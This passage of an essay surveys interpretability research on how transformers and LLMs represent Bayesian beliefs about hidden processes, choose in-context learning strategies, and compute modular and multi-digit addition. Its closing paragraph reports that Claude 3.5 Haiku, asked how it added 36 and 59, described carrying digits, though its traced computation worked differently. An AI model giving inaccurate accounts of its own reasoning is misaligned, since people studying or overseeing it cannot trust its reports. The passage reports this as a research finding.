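A second hypothesis starts from the ideal observer. Suppose a machine repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to infer where the machine is in its cycle. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs about what it will print next:

| Digits seen | A fixed 0 | A fixed 1 | A random digit | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
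|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the one after it. That second digit is certain to be 0 after 0, 1, but it is 1 with probability ¾ after 1, 0.

In general, if *η* is a row of probabilities for the hidden states, the updated belief after seeing *x* is:

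*η*′ = *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (the sum of the entries in *ηT*⁽ˣ⁾)

Each entry of the table *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance that the machine, in one state, prints *x* and moves to another.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a network trained only to predict the next symbol would represent the whole belief about the hidden state of the process producing the symbols. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in LLMs, on sequences from known hidden processes. One process had three hidden states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The researchers found the same pattern on a plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

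A second process had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (0.31). This is good evidence, though only correlational, that the network stores more than its next prediction.

### Steering the belief

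In November 2026, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested the first of these networks by intervention. They looked for the belief in three ways, then pushed the activations towards a new belief and checked whether the output changed as it should:

| Method for finding the belief | Error in reading the belief | Error after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
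| Ridge regression, which penalises large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for changes that affect the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression decoded the belief most accurately, but changing what it found had almost no effect on the output. Ridge regression was about 40 times less accurate, but changing what it found gave about 100 times better control of the output.

The explanation is in the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction in the activations:

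weight = covariance with the belief ÷ (variance + penalty)

Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.0005. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.5 and 5, so the nearly constant direction gets the larger weight. With a penalty of 0.01, the weights are about 0.5 and 0.05. In the real network, a single direction with almost no variance accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

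So the hypothesis passed a causal test, although Shai and colleagues' type of probe can point to activity the network doesn't use. The penalty doesn't guarantee success either. Emneby and colleagues chose its size by testing which value gave the best control. When they tried the method on people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, an LLM from 2023, even the best ridge direction only about halved the error.

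Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, extended the test to two processes that respond to each other. If one has three possible states and the other six, a belief about every combination needs 17 numbers, but two separate beliefs need only seven. They proved that an ideal observer can keep the beliefs separate if they start out independent, and found that transformers do so. Replacing the network's belief about one process while leaving the other belief alone closed about 98% of the gap between an edit with no effect and the accuracy the network normally achieves. This kind of edit didn't work for every process they tried.

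### Beliefs in models that nobody trained on the process

Those networks were trained only on data from the process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tested six ordinary LLMs from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families on 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes. The models had to infer the process from the sequence itself, which is called in-context learning. The researchers could read the beliefs from the activations with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99.

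Two simpler explanations were possible. A model might use only the last few letters, and Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically only as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five. For most processes, however, its activations contained more information about the belief than they did when it read sequences with only short-range patterns. A model might also store only the probabilities of the next letter. In two of the four families of processes, the activations contained more information about the belief than those probabilities could supply. Results were mixed in the third family. In the fourth, the belief and the next-letter probabilities are equivalent, so the comparison couldn't distinguish them.

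Next, the researchers replaced the belief at the last ten positions. The models' predictions shifted to those that follow from the new belief, while inserting a random belief didn't produce the shift. For these interventions, the researchers fitted a map from beliefs to activations, the reverse of their ordinary-regression probes. This map doesn't inflate directions that hardly vary, so it avoids Emneby's criticism. A more serious limitation is that changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, so it is still unclear whether the models use the additional information to predict later letters.

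Real text is less tidy than these sequences. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) trained a model on text that another model had written while researchers steered it between eight hidden states. The belief was readable in the trained model too, but *R*² was only about 0.08 higher than for a model trained on the same eight states without their usual order. Much of the result therefore came from identifying the current state rather than from having learned which states tend to follow which.

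All these studies concern what the network represents, but an algorithm also includes the steps of the computation. The formula updates the belief one symbol at a time. A transformer processes the symbols in parallel through a fixed number of layers, so it can't simply repeat the formula for every symbol in a long sequence. In Xue and Rahnev's terms, the evidence supports a Bayesian representation more strongly than explicit use of Bayes' rule.

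### Why learn one strategy and not another?

Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues applied rational analysis to in-context learning in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). They trained transformers on mixtures of tasks and compared their outputs with those of two Bayesian predictors, one with a prior over only the tasks in the training data and the other with a prior over the wider range those tasks were drawn from.

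Suppose the training data contain only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time, and a new coin gives six heads in ten tosses. The memorising predictor assigns 16 times as much probability to the 80% coin as to the 20% coin, so it predicts heads with probability 0.76. A generalising predictor with a uniform prior over biases predicts heads with probability 0.58.

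Wurgaft and colleagues proposed that training favours whichever strategy best combines fit to the data with low complexity. Memorising fits the training tasks better than generalising does, but it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows. A network may therefore generalise at first and memorise later, and the change should take disproportionately longer when there are more tasks. In three kinds of task, a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors matched the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training.

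This evidence is behavioural, so a network could produce the same average of the two predictions without calculating either one separately. The account does explain why a network's answers change during training, which the belief studies don't address. Its balance between fit and complexity also resembles resource-rational analysis. The account is most convincing where it predicts something new, such as the timing of the change.

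### One function, two algorithms

The third case, modular addition, comes more from mathematics than psychology, but it is the closest parallel in trained networks to Marr's cash register. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so with 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. In early 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned this task with 113 numbers instead of 12. They found that it placed the numbers on circles and added their angles.

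Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can learn a second procedure. The first, the Clock, works as follows for 9 + 5. The numbers are at 270° and 150° from the top. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. A network represents angles by their sines and cosines, so it has to multiply:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

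The Pizza avoids this multiplication by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. Here are four sums whose answer is 2:

| Sum | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 o'clock | 1 |
| 12 + 2 | 1 o'clock | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 7 o'clock | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | None | 0 |

The first three midpoints lie on the line from 1 o'clock to 7 o'clock, and doubling either hour gives 2 o'clock. Every other answer has its own line, so the lines cut the clock face like a pizza. The procedure fails for 10 + 4 because the two numbers are directly opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre. The sum 9 + 3 has the same midpoint but a different answer.

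Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers, so no two were exactly opposite on a circle. Their networks also used several circles with different spacing, and numbers nearly opposite on one circle can be closer together on another. Both procedures could therefore get every answer right, but the Pizza's signal weakens as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle, while the Clock's doesn't.

The researchers used this difference to identify the algorithm. In one network, they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, which makes averaging easy and multiplication hard. They kept only one circle at a time and compared the strength of each possible answer with the two formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula for about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the Clock formula fitted better. When the researchers moved gradually from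 one type of attention to the other, the algorithm changed sharply, and some networks ran more than one algorithm in parallel.

The evidence comes from an intervention and a close match between outputs and formulas, but researchers disagree about what to conclude. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that all these networks use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5, it must be 14. Each group of units similarly narrows down the answer, and together the groups determine it. A follow-up from some of the same researchers, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argues that networks with fixed and ordinary attention even have equivalent representations.

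The description in terms of remainders explains why the networks use several circles, and it may well apply to all the networks. But it doesn't predict which sums will produce a weak signal on a given circle, because that depends on whether the network multiplies or averages.

### Is there a single procedure for arithmetic?

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that four LLMs, including Llama 3 and GPT-J, did not add column by column and carry, as schools teach children to do, even though there are many worked examples of this procedure online. The models had not memorised the answers either. The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of each model that matter for short sums, and then examined single units.

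Many units followed simple rules. One might respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when the second number is even. No unit solves the problem alone, but their effects add together. For 47 + 35, some units could raise the scores of answers in the low eighties and others the scores of answers ending in 2, so that 82 scores highest. About 1.5% of the units in each of the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the models' accuracy. Switching off units whose rules applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy more than switching off the same number of other important units.

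This differs from the mixed strategies that Siegler found in children, who used one method on one trial and another on the next. In the network, many partial rules contribute to the same answer. A researcher looking for one complete procedure would miss both the children's mix of strategies and the network's partial rules.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark gave a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three LLMs represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the models add by a version of the Clock. Replacing activations with points on the fitted helix preserved much of the models' performance, which is causal evidence for the representation. The evidence for the proposed algorithm was weaker, because they couldn't isolate exactly how the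 models combine two helices into a third.

Both studies included GPT-J, and their accounts may be compatible, since one describes single units and the other describes the structure that many units share. For example, a unit that favours answers ending in 2 is responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10. The accounts would conflict only if the models' mistakes came from gaps in a collection of rules and not from imprecise angles, or the reverse.

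*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, March 2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. The researchers traced these paths in a simplified copy of the model and checked them by suppressing features in the model itself.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the studies concern answers a model gives immediately. A newer model that writes out its working can use the school method in that text, whatever it does within each step. But the counting errors that Dai and Fan found suggest that a recent model can still handle the parts of a number separately, although that evidence is only behavioural.

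When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own judgements in the same way.
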